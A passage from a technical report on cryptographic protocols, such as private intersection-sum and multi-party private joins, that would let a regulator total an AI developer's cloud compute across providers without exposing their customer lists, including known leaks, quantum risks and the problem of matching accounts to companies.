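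This takes one extra message, and the querier only has to mask a single number. It also hides more from the provider than the published variant, where the provider learns from a count of three that the developer is a customer with at least three accounts. With a masked sum, the provider cannot tell whether the developer is a customer. Several figures can still be packed into one ciphertext, but the provider would then have to return only the part that holds the sum, because the other parts may contain unrelated customers' usage.

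The drawback is that the provider cannot tell what number it is decrypting. Instead of adding ciphertexts, a dishonest querier could mask and send the ciphertext of any single account on the provider's list. The provider would see a random number as usual and return it, and the querier would learn that account's exact usage.

The querier could even read several accounts at once. Paillier encryption lets it multiply an encrypted figure by a number of its choice, so it could multiply the second figure by 1,000 and the third by 1,000,000 before adding them. For accounts of 30, 12 and 2, the total would be 2,012,030, which would reveal all three. Each ciphertext in Google's deployment has room for dozens of figures. The names would still be masked, but the largest accounts might be recognizable by their size. In the original direction, this would not help the querier, because only the provider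 sees the decrypted result.

The published reverse variant has a similar weakness. When the querier sends the list back, nothing ties each usage figure to its identifier, so a dishonest querier could attach one account's figure to every identifier. The provider would still count three matches and return a total from which the querier could calculate that account's figure. Neither method is safe unless the provider can rely on the querier to follow the steps or the parties add protection against malicious behavior. If the querier is a regulator running audited software, the masked sum seems the better choice because it reveals less to the provider and requires less work.

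### One sum for each developer

A regulator asking about several developers at once can use Ion and colleagues' segmented variant, which divides the querier's list into groups. No identifier may appear in two groups. The provider shuffles the values within each group but keeps the groups separate. It masks, encrypts and sends its whole customer list only once, rather than once for each developer, and the querier compares that list with each group in turn.

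At provider A, three groups, one each for the developer and the two other companies in the earlier example, would produce sums of 44, 70 and 0. In the original direction, the provider would see all three sums, so the querier would need to add a separate random number to each.

The provider can see how many groups there are and how large each one is. Shuffling also doesn't protect a group that contains only one identifier. If the querier enters a company under a single registration number and gets a count of 1, it learns that this number is on the provider's list.

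### What the secrecy rests on

The secrecy of the masks depends on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption. For a point g on the curve and two secret exponents a and b, the assumption is that someone who sees g, gᵃ and gᵇ cannot tell gᵃᵇ from a random point. If the provider could easily tell the two apart, it could guess two of the querier's identifiers and test whether the same exponent had masked both. The secrecy of the usage figures depends on a separate assumption about Paillier encryption, which fails if anyone can factor n into its two primes.

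A large quantum computer would defeat both by using Shor's algorithm to find secret exponents and factor large numbers. According to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), no quantum computer could yet break a real-world key, but an attacker can record encrypted data now and decrypt it once such a machine exists.

The querier would be well placed to do this. In the example with remainders of 23, it sent the provider 8 and got back 16, so it would need to work out that 5 is the exponent that turns 8 into 16. In a real run the values come back in shuffled order, but with five identifiers there are at most five pairings to try. Once the querier has the exponent, it can remove the provider's mask from every account on the list and compare the plain hashes that remain with the hashes of known companies. If it also factors n, it can read the usage figure next to each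 name. A query about one developer would then have exposed the provider's entire customer list. The provider could attack the querier's list in a similar way, by guessing one identifier, working out the exponent and checking it against the others.

Better encryption of the connection would not prevent this, because the querier and the provider receive the messages in readable form and can store them. Ion and colleagues describe companies that exchanged their files over a standard encrypted internet connection, and a quantum-resistant connection would only keep eavesdroppers out. How much this matters depends on how long the information stays sensitive. An AI developer's 2026 usage may be of little interest to competitors ten years later, but the provider's list may also include defense contractors and government agencies, whose dealings could stay sensitive for much longer.

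A more immediate concern arose in December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the affected systems and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, writes in *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* that it understands the advance to work on ordinary computers. Its engineers are assuming that well-resourced governments may now be able to break at least one widely used system.

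Google's deployment of private intersection-sum masked its identifiers on an elliptic curve called P-256, under the name prime256v1. Several cryptographers suspect that this curve has a weakness, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*. If the weakness lets an attacker recover secret exponents, the attacker could remove the masks, just as one with a quantum computer could. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announces that from March 15, 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use P-256. Nadim Kobeissi, who runs a cryptography consultancy, told CNA that nothing in the browser makers' response indicates that they believe anyone can break the curve in practice today.

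The deployment's Paillier key also looks short today. Its primes were 768 bits long, which makes the modulus n 1,536 bits. RSA also depends on the difficulty of factoring, and Mozilla dates the 2,048-bit minimum for RSA keys to 2014. Anyone who builds the protocol for cloud compute should therefore not copy Google's settings. Mozilla's stopgaps are the larger curve P-384 and 4,096-bit RSA keys, and the protocol would work the same way with a curve and a modulus of those sizes.

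### Versions that could resist a quantum computer

Larger keys would not protect against a quantum computer for long, so a longer-term solution requires different mathematics. Ion and colleagues tested a version that encrypts the usage figures with Ring-LWE, a lattice-based method, instead of Paillier. Ring-LWE also allows encrypted numbers to be added, and this version needed less computing time than the original. But it still masked the identifiers with secret exponents, so an attacker with a quantum computer could recover the customer list, though not the usage figures.

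Another of their protocols replaces the exponents with oblivious transfer. In the form they use, one party gets a scrambled version of its identifier that depends on the other party's secret key, without revealing the identifier to that other party. They also tested this protocol with lattice encryption for both the identifiers and the usage figures. That leaves 128 opening exchanges that a quantum computer could attack because they use conventional public-key methods, but cryptographers know how to build those from lattices too. A quantum-resistant intersection-sum therefore looks feasible, but no published protocol seems to have been designed and proved secure for that purpose.

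Some researchers are instead designing set-intersection protocols that run on quantum hardware. *Verifiable and Collusion-Resistant Multi-Party Quantum Private Set Operations* (2026) traces this work back to 2015. Some of these protocols require a server with strong quantum capabilities, which makes them of little use to cloud providers that want to use their existing computers.

Recent results have also raised some doubt about lattice cryptography. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on the subject, based on work by an unreleased Claude model. One describes a quantum attack on certain problems with extra algebraic structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of independent cryptographers quoted by thezvi, says these include some versions of Ring-LWE. The attack beats earlier methods only for keys far larger than those in use. Three researchers who reviewed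 the paper called the attack completely impractical, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless has less long-term confidence in structured lattices than before, and more in unstructured ones. This matters for private intersection-sum because lattice encryption gets its efficiency from the extra structure. The article also quotes Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who wants researchers to find other foundations for computing on encrypted data, at least as a backup.

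Ring-LWE still seems a reasonable choice for the usage figures, since the attack does not threaten keys of practical size and Paillier has a known quantum weakness. The review group recommends building systems so that operators can quickly replace one method with another. Switching would be fairly easy here because the parties generate new keys for each run, but it would protect only future runs, since the other party may have kept the messages from earlier ones.

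### Whether Google still uses the protocol

Ion and colleagues first posted their paper in June 2019 and described a system that had been in use for several years. It is not clear whether Google still runs it. Google's open-source version is still available, but the company says it is not an officially supported product.

Google's newer advertising tools rely on trusted execution environments, also called hardware enclaves. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that hides data from the machine's operator while a program processes it. It can also produce a signed statement of which program it is running, so data owners can check the program before sending anything. *Simpler data privacy for advertisers with confidential matching* (Janardhan, 2024) introduced a service that compares advertisers' customer lists with Google's data inside such an enclave.

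According to Google's help pages, the service is now the default for Customer Match, which lets advertisers show ads to people on their own customer lists. Customer Match produces a list of matched users rather than a sales total. But Janardhan also announced plans to extend enclaves to enhanced conversions, a tool for measuring what people do after seeing an ad, which is much closer to the original use of private intersection-sum. Google is clearly putting its effort into enclaves, but neither source mentions the older protocol, so Google may still be using it.

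A program inside an enclave could also total compute. It could read every provider's list, add up each customer's usage and report only the customers whose totals exceed the threshold, which an intersection-sum cannot do. But the providers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the hardware, rather than the mathematical assumptions behind the protocol. They would also have to agree on where to host the enclave. Google's enclaves run on Google Cloud, which would itself be part of the inquiry, so its competitors might well insist on a different host.

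## Deciding which accounts belong to one developer

Private intersection-sum matches two identifiers only if they are exactly the same. "Example AI, Inc." and "Example AI Inc" become unrelated points on the curve. The parties can agree to convert names to lowercase and remove spaces and punctuation before hashing, but this doesn't help if one provider holds a billing email and another holds a tax number. Ion and colleagues assume that both sides already hold the same kind of identifier, and treat finding one as an important but "orthogonal" problem.

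One missed account can change the answer when totalling cloud compute, whereas a few missed shoppers hardly change an advertising total. In the running example, if the querier lacks the identifier for the 40-unit account at provider B, the developer's total falls from 102 to 62. Because the matches are hidden, nobody can check them for mistakes afterwards. A sum of zero may mean that the developer rents nothing from a provider, or that the provider lists it under another name.

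### Candidate identifiers

An ideal identifier would be on file for every account, the same across all of a developer's accounts, different from every other developer's, and hard to guess. The secret masks don't stop a querier from testing a guess by entering it in a run of the protocol.

| Identifier | Who has one | Same on all of a developer's accounts? | Easy to guess? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Entity Identifier | Mainly companies that trade in financial markets | Yes, within one legal entity | Yes, the full list is public |
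| Tax or company number | Nearly every registered company | Yes, within one legal entity and one register | Often, since many are public |
| Web domain | Most businesses | Often, but a company may own several | Yes |
| Billing email | Nearly every account | Often not | Sometimes |
| Card or bank details | Accounts that pay that way | Often not | Not without inside knowledge |

A Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies an organization worldwide. The *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026), published by GLEIF, the foundation that oversees the codes, counts about 3.1 million active LEIs in mid-2026, including about 335,000 in the United States. Many start-ups will not have an LEI. Holders are supposed to renew their details every year, but only 62% of LEIs were in good standing, and in China the non-renewal rate was 97.8%. A lapsed code can still produce a match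 because the code does not change, but the address and parent company listed under it may be out of date.

Tax numbers cover more companies, and providers often already have them for invoicing. Company registration numbers are less convenient in the United States, where each state keeps its own register. A company formed in Delaware that also registers in California has a different number in each state, so the parties would have to agree on which register to use.

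The domain of a billing email is more useful for matching accounts than the full address, since it is usually the same for the whole company. Full addresses are a poor choice because AWS does not let two accounts share an owner's email address, so a developer with three accounts there has three addresses. AWS also recommends shared mailboxes or distribution lists over personal addresses, and a regulator would have no easy way to find these out. If the parties match on domains, they would have to exclude public email services such as Gmail, whose domain would match thousands of unrelated customers.

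Payment details have a similar problem, because a regulator would need every card and bank account that the developer uses, and companies change cards. In general, identifiers that are easy for a regulator to look up are also easy for a dishonest querier to guess.

Tax numbers and LEIs therefore look like the best candidates, but they require one change to the provider's list. All three of the developer's accounts at provider A would have the same tax number, so the querier would see the same masked value three times and could count every other customer's accounts in the same way. The provider should first combine the accounts into a single entry of 44 units, which produces one match instead of three.

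### Who owns an account

A tax number identifies a legal entity, and a developer may consist of several. Somebody has to decide before the run which ones count.

Suppose the 18-unit account at provider B belongs to a subsidiary with its own tax number. If the querier enters only the parent's number, the total is 84 instead of 102. The querier has to decide which subsidiaries to include, and public records may not help much. According to GLEIF, 4% of organizations with an LEI report a direct parent that also has one, 4% report a parent without one, 89% report no parent, and 3% have information that is not public. Many of the 89% may be independent. But even where the parent has an LEI, the issuers had fully confirmed only 51% of the relationships, and 43% relied entirely on information from the company. A regulator would do better to require a list of subsidiaries from the developer and compare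 it with audited financial statements.

A joint venture is harder to assign. GLEIF counts one company as another's parent if it includes the other in its consolidated accounts. Accounting rules generally keep a jointly controlled venture out of both owners' consolidated accounts, so by this test it usually has no parent. If the 18-unit account belongs to a venture that the developer half owns, the total is 84 without the venture, 93 with half of it and 102 with all of it. Leaving it out undercounts if the venture trains models for the developer, and including all of it overcounts if the other owner uses half. Lawmakers or the regulator have to choose the rule. If they choose to count half, the querier can put the venture in a separate group, as Ion and colleagues' segmented variant allows, and halve that group's sum.

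When a developer rents compute through a reseller, the cloud provider may not know who the developer is, because the account is in the reseller's name. The developer's total is then too low. Adding the reseller's tax number to the query would make the total too high, since it would include the usage of all the reseller's other clients. Only the reseller knows how to divide the usage, so it could take part as a provider with its own list of clients. The querier would then have to leave the reseller's number out of the run with the original provider, to avoid counting the same usage twice.

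A start-up that uses a university's account causes the same two errors. Its total is too low if the querier enters the start-up's own number, and too high if the querier enters the university's number, which also covers every other laboratory's usage. A reseller has to divide up usage to bill its clients, but a university may never have done so. It would have to decide which projects belong to the start-up and label them so that the provider could enter them separately.

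When companies merge, the total depends on the date from which the acquired company's usage counts. Suppose the second company in the earlier example, which used 90 units in the year, buys the third, which used 65, at the end of June. Leaving out the third company's accounts gives 90, which is too low because it misses their usage after the purchase. Including them for the whole year gives 155, which is too high for what the buyer controlled. If the third company's usage was even over the year, counting only the second half gives 122.5. Providers could supply this figure if they entered usage by month. The regulator would have to set one date for all providers, since each might otherwise use the day it updated its own records. Even 122.5 could be too low for a particular model if the buyer continued training one that the third company had started, because the total omits the compute used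 on it before the merger.

### Matching on several identifiers

A provider may have a tax number for some accounts and only a web domain for others, so it makes sense to match on both. Meta developed a method for doing this in advertising. *Multi-key Private Matching for Compute* (Buddhavarapu, Case and colleagues, 2021) argues that using several identifiers can greatly improve the number and quality of matches.

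An ordinary intersection-sum can also use two kinds of identifier, but it may count an account twice. Suppose provider A has the developer's tax number on the 30-unit and 12-unit accounts, and the developer's domain on the 30-unit and 2-unit accounts. It enters 42 units under the tax number and 32 under the domain. A querier with both identifiers gets 74 instead of 44, because both entries include the 30-unit account. The developer's total rises from 102 to 132. The same mistake could wrongly put the second company over the threshold. It used 90 units, but counting its 20 units at provider B twice would raise its total to 110.

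Provider A could instead enter each account once, under its tax number if it has one and otherwise under its domain. That gives the correct sum of 44. But if the tax number on the 30-unit account belongs to a subsidiary that the querier does not know about, the sum leaves out the account, even though its domain would have matched. The provider should use the domain only when the tax number fails to match, but it cannot learn from the protocol which tax numbers fail.

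Meta's solution builds on Private-ID, an earlier protocol described in Meta's *Private matching for compute*. Private-ID masks and compares a single kind of identifier, much as intersection-sum does, but it returns random ID numbers instead of a sum. Each party learns the IDs of its own records. Matching records get the same ID, but neither party can tell which of its records matched, only how many did. The parties then feed their data into a separate secure computation, which uses the IDs to line up the records and add the values. They can reuse the IDs, so a provider could match its accounts once and add new usage figures every month.

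The multi-key version lets each record have several identifiers in order of priority. *Delegated Multi-key Private Matching for Compute* (Buddhavarapu, Case and colleagues, 2023) describes the process as a "waterfall". The protocol first compares all records on the top identifier, then compares those still unmatched on the next one, and so on. A record drops out once it matches, so it cannot be counted twice.

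However, this version pairs each record with at most one record on the other side. That suits advertising, where both records should describe one person, but a developer may have many accounts. If three accounts at provider A match the querier's one record for the developer, the protocol picks one of them at random, and the sum is 30, 12 or 2 instead of 44. The provider can prevent this by combining the accounts beforehand. Buddhavarapu and colleagues also describe a version in which a separate server does the matching and can keep several matches for each record, up to a set limit.

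### A join that removes duplicates

A newer protocol from TikTok hides more than Meta's does. Lu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Join Operations in Multi-Identifier Databases*, give each party a table with one column for each kind of identifier. No value may appear twice in a column, so provider A would again have to combine the developer's accounts into one row, with the tax number, the domain and 44 units of usage. The protocol then works as follows:

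1. For each column, it looks up every row of the querier's table in the provider's table. This produces a match flag, which is 1 or 0, and a usage figure. Each party receives only a random-looking share of these values, and it takes both shares to read them.
2. The lookups leave the rows in a different order for each column. A second protocol lines them up again without revealing the order to the provider.
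3. For each row, the protocol goes through the columns in order of priority and keeps only the first match.

The last step uses a running sum q and a marker c, which both start at 0. If b is the match flag for a column and u is the usage figure, the protocol replaces q with

q + (1 − c) × b × u

and sets c to 1 if b is 1. For the developer, the tax number matches first, so q becomes 44 and c becomes 1. The domain also matches, but it adds (1 − 1) × 1 × 44 = 0, and the sum stays at 44.

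This rule removes duplicates within each of the querier's rows, which can leave accounts out of a compute total. Suppose provider B lists the parent's tax number on the 40-unit account, and an unknown subsidiary's tax number and the developer's domain on the 18-unit account. The querier enters the parent's tax number and the domain in one row. The tax number matches the 40-unit account, and the protocol then discards the domain's match as a duplicate, even though it is for a different account. The developer's total comes out as 84, without the 18 units.

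If the querier puts the tax number and the domain in separate rows, it gets the correct 58 from provider B. But provider A's combined entry now matches both rows, so its 44 units count as 88. In a worked example by Lu and colleagues, one record in the second table likewise appears twice in the result.

Swapping the two tables should solve both problems. The protocol would look up each of the provider's rows in the querier's table and count it once if any of its identifiers matched. This is an inference from the design, and Lu and colleagues do not test the swap for this purpose. The swap would also take more work, because they assume the protocol looks up rows from the shorter table.

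Lu and colleagues prove that semi-honest parties learn only the sizes of the tables and the final result. Unlike Private-ID and the original intersection-sum, the protocol does not reveal the number of matches. With a million records on each side and five kinds of identifier, the protocol took 200 seconds on one processor core, while Meta's multi-key protocol took 299 seconds on 48 virtual cores for the matching alone. The test on real data used 5 million records from each of two snapshots of North Carolina's voter register and took 682 seconds on two cores. But it matched on only one identifier, so it is weak evidence of how well the priority rule handles inconsistent records.

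### What Meta's multi-key protocol gives away

*Beyond the Output* (Raguso, Falzon et al., 2026) compares what Meta's multi-key protocol is meant to reveal with what the parties actually receive. The intended output is the set of random IDs and each party's list of which IDs belong to its own records. But the party that does the matching also receives a copy of both tables with a random code in place of each identifier, and the same identifier has the same code throughout the run. The other party receives a coded copy of the matching party's table only.

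If the querier does the matching, it can therefore see how many identifiers the provider holds for each customer and which records share identifiers. A group of 40 accounts with the same domain would stand out, even without a name. Meta's researchers knew about this leak but considered it acceptable because they thought it would matter only over several runs.

Raguso and colleagues show that an attacker can reconstruct part of the other party's table from a single run. The attacker follows every step of the protocol but chooses its own input, so a proof of semi-honest security does not rule the attack out. To read the provider's table, the attacker must work out which code stands for which identifier. The protocol shuffles the attacker's records but keeps the identifiers within each record in order. In the simplest attack, the attacker puts every identifier of interest into one long record,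 so the first code stands for the first identifier, the second for the second, and so on. It then looks for these codes in the provider's table and learns which of the identifiers the provider holds and which of them appear together in the same record. For identifiers it did not enter, the attacker sees only codes.

One enormous record would be easy to notice, so Raguso and colleagues also designed attacks with more ordinary-looking input. In one, the attacker numbers its records in binary, using two dummy identifiers as 0 and 1. Another adds at most two values to each record and links the records in a chain. The first company's record ends with an email address from the second company's record, which ends with one from the third, and so on. The links remain after the coding, so the attacker can follow them to put its records back in order and decode every identifier it entered.

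Raguso and colleagues tested the attacks on artificial records, each with an email address, a phone number, an IP address and an advertising ID. The victim had 10,000 records and the attacker between 5,000 and 15,000. The long-record attack took 38 to 112 milliseconds, the chain 66 to 214, and the binary numbering 266 to 884. These times cover the attacker's calculations but not the protocol run. The experiments did not measure accuracy, because the reconstruction is exact by design for every identifier the attacker enters. An attacker with only the intended output would need repeated runs, up to about one for each record on its list.

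In the case of cloud compute, a querier with permission to ask about one developer could add a few hundred other AI companies to the query and use the attack to learn which of them were the provider's customers. The attack would not reveal usage figures, because the coded tables contain only identifiers. If the provider did the matching instead, it could use the same attack to learn which of its customers the querier was asking about. Meta's developers acknowledged the leak in March 2026 and told Raguso and colleagues that no production system uses the protocol.

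Providers could avoid multi-key matching by recording the same kind of company number for every large customer and combining accounts that share a number. This would probably require a new rule in the United States, since Egan and Heim found in 2023 that cloud providers there had no duty to verify their customers' identities. The method would work for a developer that cooperates or miscounts, but it would not link an undisclosed shell company's accounts to the developer, because the shell company has its own number.

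## Adding over more than two providers

The simplest design is the one in the running example, where the querier runs the two-party protocol with each provider and adds the results. The providers don't have to communicate with each other. If the querier hides the sums from them with a random number, as described earlier, they would also learn nothing more by sharing what they each saw.

Mouris (2024) considers repeating the protocol inefficient in advertising, where one publisher may deal with many advertisers, and proposes that the advertisers delegate the calculation to another party. Repetition is less of a problem for compute, because only a handful of providers can host the largest training runs.

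The bigger drawback is that the querier learns the subtotals of 44, 58 and 0, which show how the developer divides its compute among the providers. A regulator checking a legal threshold needs only the total, 102. The split is commercially sensitive because provider B could use it to work out how much business it could win from provider A.

### Random numbers that cancel

The providers can hide the subtotals by adding random numbers that cancel out. Each pair of providers agrees on a secret number, which one adds to its result and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B choose 300, A and C choose 120, and B and C choose 450, and numbers wrap around to 0 after 999.

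| Provider | Subtotal | Adjustment | What the querier gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | + 300 + 120 | 464 |
| B | 58 | − 300 + 450 | 208 |
| C | 0 | − 120 − 450 | 430 |
| Total | 102 | 0 | 1,102, which wraps around to 102 |

Each result on its own could be any number from 0 to 999, but the three still add up to the right total. The method works with the masked-sum version of the protocol. Provider A decrypts 44 plus the querier's random number, adds its own 420 and returns the result. The querier subtracts its random number and gets 464.

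In practice each provider has its own Paillier key, so the results would wrap around at different points and the random numbers would not cancel. The providers could avoid this by choosing random numbers of about 100 bits, which are far larger than any usage figure and so hide it, but are far too small to wrap around. The querier can then add the results as ordinary positive and negative numbers.

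Private addition is well studied. *Private Weighted Sum Aggregation* (Alexandru and Pappas, 2020) reviews schemes that give an aggregator the sum of several parties' numbers, and extends them to weighted sums. Judging from how the two methods work, cancelling numbers could be combined with a masked intersection-sum, but the combination would need its own security proof.

Using a separate number for each pair limits what the querier can learn by colluding with a provider. If provider A told the querier its two numbers, the querier could work out A's 44 and the combined 58 at B and C. It could not split the 58 between B and C, because it would not know the 450 they share. The querier would need help from two of the three providers to learn the third's figure, whereas with only two providers it would need help from just one.

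The method also works only if every provider finishes the run. If provider C drops out, its two numbers stay in the total and make it useless. The querier could start again with only A and B, but if it had totals both with and without C, it could subtract one from the other to get C's share. The providers should therefore agree in advance on who takes part.

A dishonest querier can get a subtotal more easily by running the protocol properly with provider A and sending B and C an encryption of zero instead of the developer's usage. The random numbers still cancel, so the "total" is A's 44. B and C would not notice, because they cannot tell what they are decrypting.

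Even an honest querier can tell which providers the developer uses, because it sees three matches at A, two at B and none at C. The random numbers hide only how much the developer rents from each one. Combining the developer's accounts under one tax number changes the counts to one, one and zero, which still shows that the developer uses A and B but not C. A version that hides the count, such as the inner-product one, could fix this if each provider can add its random number before the querier reads the result.

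### Customers on every list

A single protocol for all the parties might avoid separate counts. Dong and colleagues define one, a multi-party intersection-sum, but it counts only customers on every provider's list, so it misses a developer that uses only some of the providers.

Their protocol also relies on numbers that cancel. One party acts as the leader. For each identifier on the leader's list, every party gets a random-looking number, and these numbers add up to zero only if all the parties hold the identifier. A second set of numbers then adds up to the usage attached to that identifier. All the parties learn how many identifiers appear on all the lists, and the leader also learns the sum. The security proof assumes semi-honest parties but allows for collusion among any of them, so the providers would not have to trust any particular participant not to share its data.

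This function answers only one of the three earlier questions about totals, the one about shared customers. In the example, none of the three companies rents from all three providers, so the count and the sum are both 0. If the second company used another 5 units at provider C, the count would be 1 and the sum would be 95. The leader would then learn that company's exact total, but not its name.

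Dong and colleagues' wider framework comes closer to what a querier needs. In their example, a social services organization wants to know which people on welfare have cancer. The hospitals' lists must be merged without anyone seeing the merged list, and then compared with the welfare rolls. A querier could compare the developer's identifiers with the providers' merged customer lists in the same way. It would learn that each of the five identifiers is on some provider's list, but not that three are at provider A and two at provider B.

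The framework's built-in sum works only for identifiers that appear on every list. For a merged list, the framework can return the matches in a hidden form, but the parties would then need another secure computation to look up and add the usage figures.

### Joined records for a regulator

A regulator that wants to study shared customers may have no list of its own to enter. *Labeled Delegated PSI and its Applications in the Public Sector* (2025) points out that many multi-party protocols do not suit a body like this, which collects data but has none to contribute. Lehmann, Mouchet and Sidorenko, in *Multi-Party Private Join* (2026), design a protocol for such a receiver. Instead of a sum, it delivers the values themselves, lined up by customer but without the identifiers. With cloud compute, it would work as follows:

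1. Each provider encrypts its identifiers and usage figures with the receiver's public key and uploads them to a helper.
2. The helper turns each encrypted identifier into an encrypted pseudonym, which is the same for the same customer at every provider. It puts a second lock on each usage figure and attaches one share of the information needed to open it. It then shuffles all the entries and sends them to the receiver.
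3. The receiver decrypts the pseudonyms and groups the entries that belong together. It can open a group only if it has a share from every provider.

The helper handles only encrypted data and learns nothing except the lengths of the lists. The providers upload once and can then go offline. In a test with six sources of about 250,000 records each, the whole process took 195 seconds.

Like the intersection-sum, this protocol reveals nothing about the developer's usage, because provider C has no entry for the developer. The receiver would still learn that three customers each use two of the providers, because three pseudonyms occur twice each.

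Lehmann and colleagues also outline a version that opens a group when a customer appears in at least a minimum number of tables. They suggest using it to find people who pay tax in more than one state of a federation. With a minimum of two, the receiver in the compute example would get three nameless records: 44 and 58, 70 and 20, and 35 and 30. It could add each pair to get 102, 90 and 65, and see that one customer is above 100.

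This would help a lot in finding any customer over the threshold. It leaves out customers who use only one provider, but that provider can see their whole total without a protocol. The regulator could then ask provider A which customer used 44 units. The drawback is that the regulator sees how every shared customer divides its usage, including the two companies below the threshold. Removing the names may not protect those companies much, because a very large usage figure can identify a company. This version also tells the receiver which provider each entry came from.

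The helper and the receiver must not collude. The providers encrypt everything with the receiver's key, so a helper that passed on the original uploads would give the receiver every customer list in full. The security proof allows a semi-honest helper to collude with some of the providers, so one of the providers could act as the helper. But if the receiver is a regulator, it may have the legal power to order the helper to hand over its files. The providers would then want a helper that the regulator can't compel, or a law that protects the uploads.

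### Customers at several providers

Over-threshold intersection finds the items that appear on at least a set number of lists. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) applies it to detecting cyberattacks on Canadian universities and research institutions. CANARIE, which runs these institutions' shared network, already flags an outside internet address as suspicious if it contacts several of them within a short time. An earlier study found that this rule catches 95% of attacks on multiple institutions. But the institutions have to send CANARIE their full connection logs, which include the addresses of ordinary visitors.

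In the private version, each institution turns every address into a point on a curve. With a threshold of two, the simplest case, the curve is a straight line through zero. The institutions share a secret key, and a hash made with it sets the line's slope for each address. Suppose an address gets a slope of 7. The first institution sends the line's height at 1, which is 7, and the second sends its height at 2, which is 14. An aggregator draws a line through the two points, finds that it passes through zero, and concludes that both came from the same address. If the second institution's address had a slope of 5, it would send 10, and the line through the two points would miss zero, so there would be no match. A threshold of three needs a curve that takes three points to determine, and so on.

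The aggregator cannot tell which points belong together, and trying every combination would take far too long. Arpaci and colleagues therefore have each institution use a hash to place its points in a table, so the aggregator only compares points in the same position. Sometimes two addresses hash to the same position and one has to be left out. The institutions make 20 differently arranged tables, which reduces the chance of missing a match to below one in a trillion.

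The researchers tested the method separately on each hour of logs that 54 institutions collected over a week in November 2023, with a threshold of three. On average, 33 institutions had data for a given hour, and the longest list had about 144,000 addresses. The aggregator took 170 seconds on average and 438 seconds at most, on a server with 80 processor cores. These times exclude the institutions' work of preparing the points. Arpaci and colleagues estimate that the best earlier method would have needed several days for an average hour.

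There are two ways to set up the system, with different rules about collusion. In the simpler one, the institutions share a secret key, and none of them may give it to the aggregator, because the aggregator could use it to test guesses against every list. The other setup divides the key among several key holders and is safe as long as at least one holder does not collude with the aggregator. One of the participants can then serve as the aggregator, but preparing the points takes about ten times as long.

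With cloud providers, each provider would learn which of its customers also appear at enough others, and the aggregator would learn which providers share a customer, but not the customer's name. Counting providers is a poor substitute for measuring compute. In the example, a threshold of two flags all three companies, although only the developer exceeds 100 units, and a threshold of three flags none. The count is a warning sign in intrusion detection because an outside address rarely has a good reason to contact many institutions, but a company may have ordinary reasons to use several clouds.

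The method could give a rough measure of compute if each provider entered several lists instead of one. Provider A's first list would contain every customer, its second those with more than 20 units, its third those with more than 40, and so on up to 80. A customer with 44 units would be on three of A's five lists. Three providers would enter 15 lists in total, and the aggregator would look for customers on at least six.

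| Customer | Lists at A | Lists at B | Lists at C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer (102 units) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Second company (90 units) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Third company (65 units) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Here, the rule flags only the developer. It catches every customer above 100 units whose usage at each provider is 100 or less, and a provider can identify on its own any customer who uses more than 100 units there. The rule would also wrongly flag some customers below the threshold, but only if they used more than 60 units. The aggregator would have to check 5,005 combinations of lists, slightly fewer than for 33 institutions with a threshold of three, although each check would take longer. The aggregator would also learn roughly how much each flagged customer used at each provider. This use is an inference from the design, and Arpaci and colleagues do not propose it.

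### Finding any customer above a line

An exact search would reveal only the customers whose totals are above the threshold. *SEPIA* (Burkhart, Strasser and colleagues, 2010) describes a system built at ETH Zurich that can do this for network security. Network operators enter security alerts, each with a weight for its frequency or severity. The system reveals an alert only if enough operators report it and its combined weight reaches a set level. For compute, the alert would be a customer's tax number and the weight would be the customer's usage.

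Each provider splits every tax number and usage figure into random-looking shares and gives one to each of several servers. The servers can add and multiply the hidden numbers by working on their shares. To test whether two tax numbers a and b are equal, they calculate

1 − (a − b)^(p − 1)

and keep the remainder after division by a prime number p. If the two are equal, the result is 1. If they differ, the result is 0, because any number that p does not divide leaves a remainder of 1 when raised to the power p − 1. With p = 23, for example, 3²² leaves a remainder of 1.

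The servers multiply each usage figure by the result of this test and add up the products. For the developer, the 44 at A and the 58 at B count in full and every other company's usage counts as zero, which gives 102. The servers compare this hidden total with the threshold and reveal only the answer, yes or no. If it is yes, they also reveal the tax number, the total and the providers that reported it. The second and third companies stay hidden.

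The system does not reveal the individual usage figures, but it sends the result to everyone who entered data. Provider A could subtract its own 44 from 102 and learn that the developer used 58 units at B. For compute totals, the servers should send the result only to the regulator.

A majority of the servers must be honest, so with three servers, no two may combine their shares. If the three providers ran one server each, any two could together read the third's customer list, so involving outside organizations would be safer.

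The servers also must compare every tax number on one list with every number on the others, so doubling the length of the lists quadruples the work. The main tests used only 30 alerts per operator. With up to 25 operators and nine servers, a run took less than three and a half minutes on the desktop computers of the time. Lists of millions of accounts would be impractical, but providers could leave out any customer that used less than 1 unit. One unit is about 690,000 hours on an H100, so few customers would remain. Lowering the threshold from 100 to 98 would make up for the missing usage, because a customer above 100 can be below 1 unit at no more than two of the three providers, so less than 2 units would be left out of its total.

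Burkhart and Dimitropoulos describe another function of the same system, which reveals only the customers with the largest totals. This function suits a ranking better than a legal threshold. A regulator that asked for the top three would get all the companies in the example, whether or not they were above the threshold, and one that asked for only the top company would miss any others above it.

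*Mastic* (Mouris, Patton and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for much longer lists. It finds the inputs whose combined weight exceeds a threshold, called "weighted heavy hitters". Two servers hold shares of the data and search the identifiers from the beginning, one bit at a time. With decimal digits instead of bits, they would first compute a separate usage total for the customers whose numbers start with each digit. They would then drop every group below the threshold, split the remaining groups by the next digit, and continue until they reached complete customer numbers. This avoids comparing every pair of customers.

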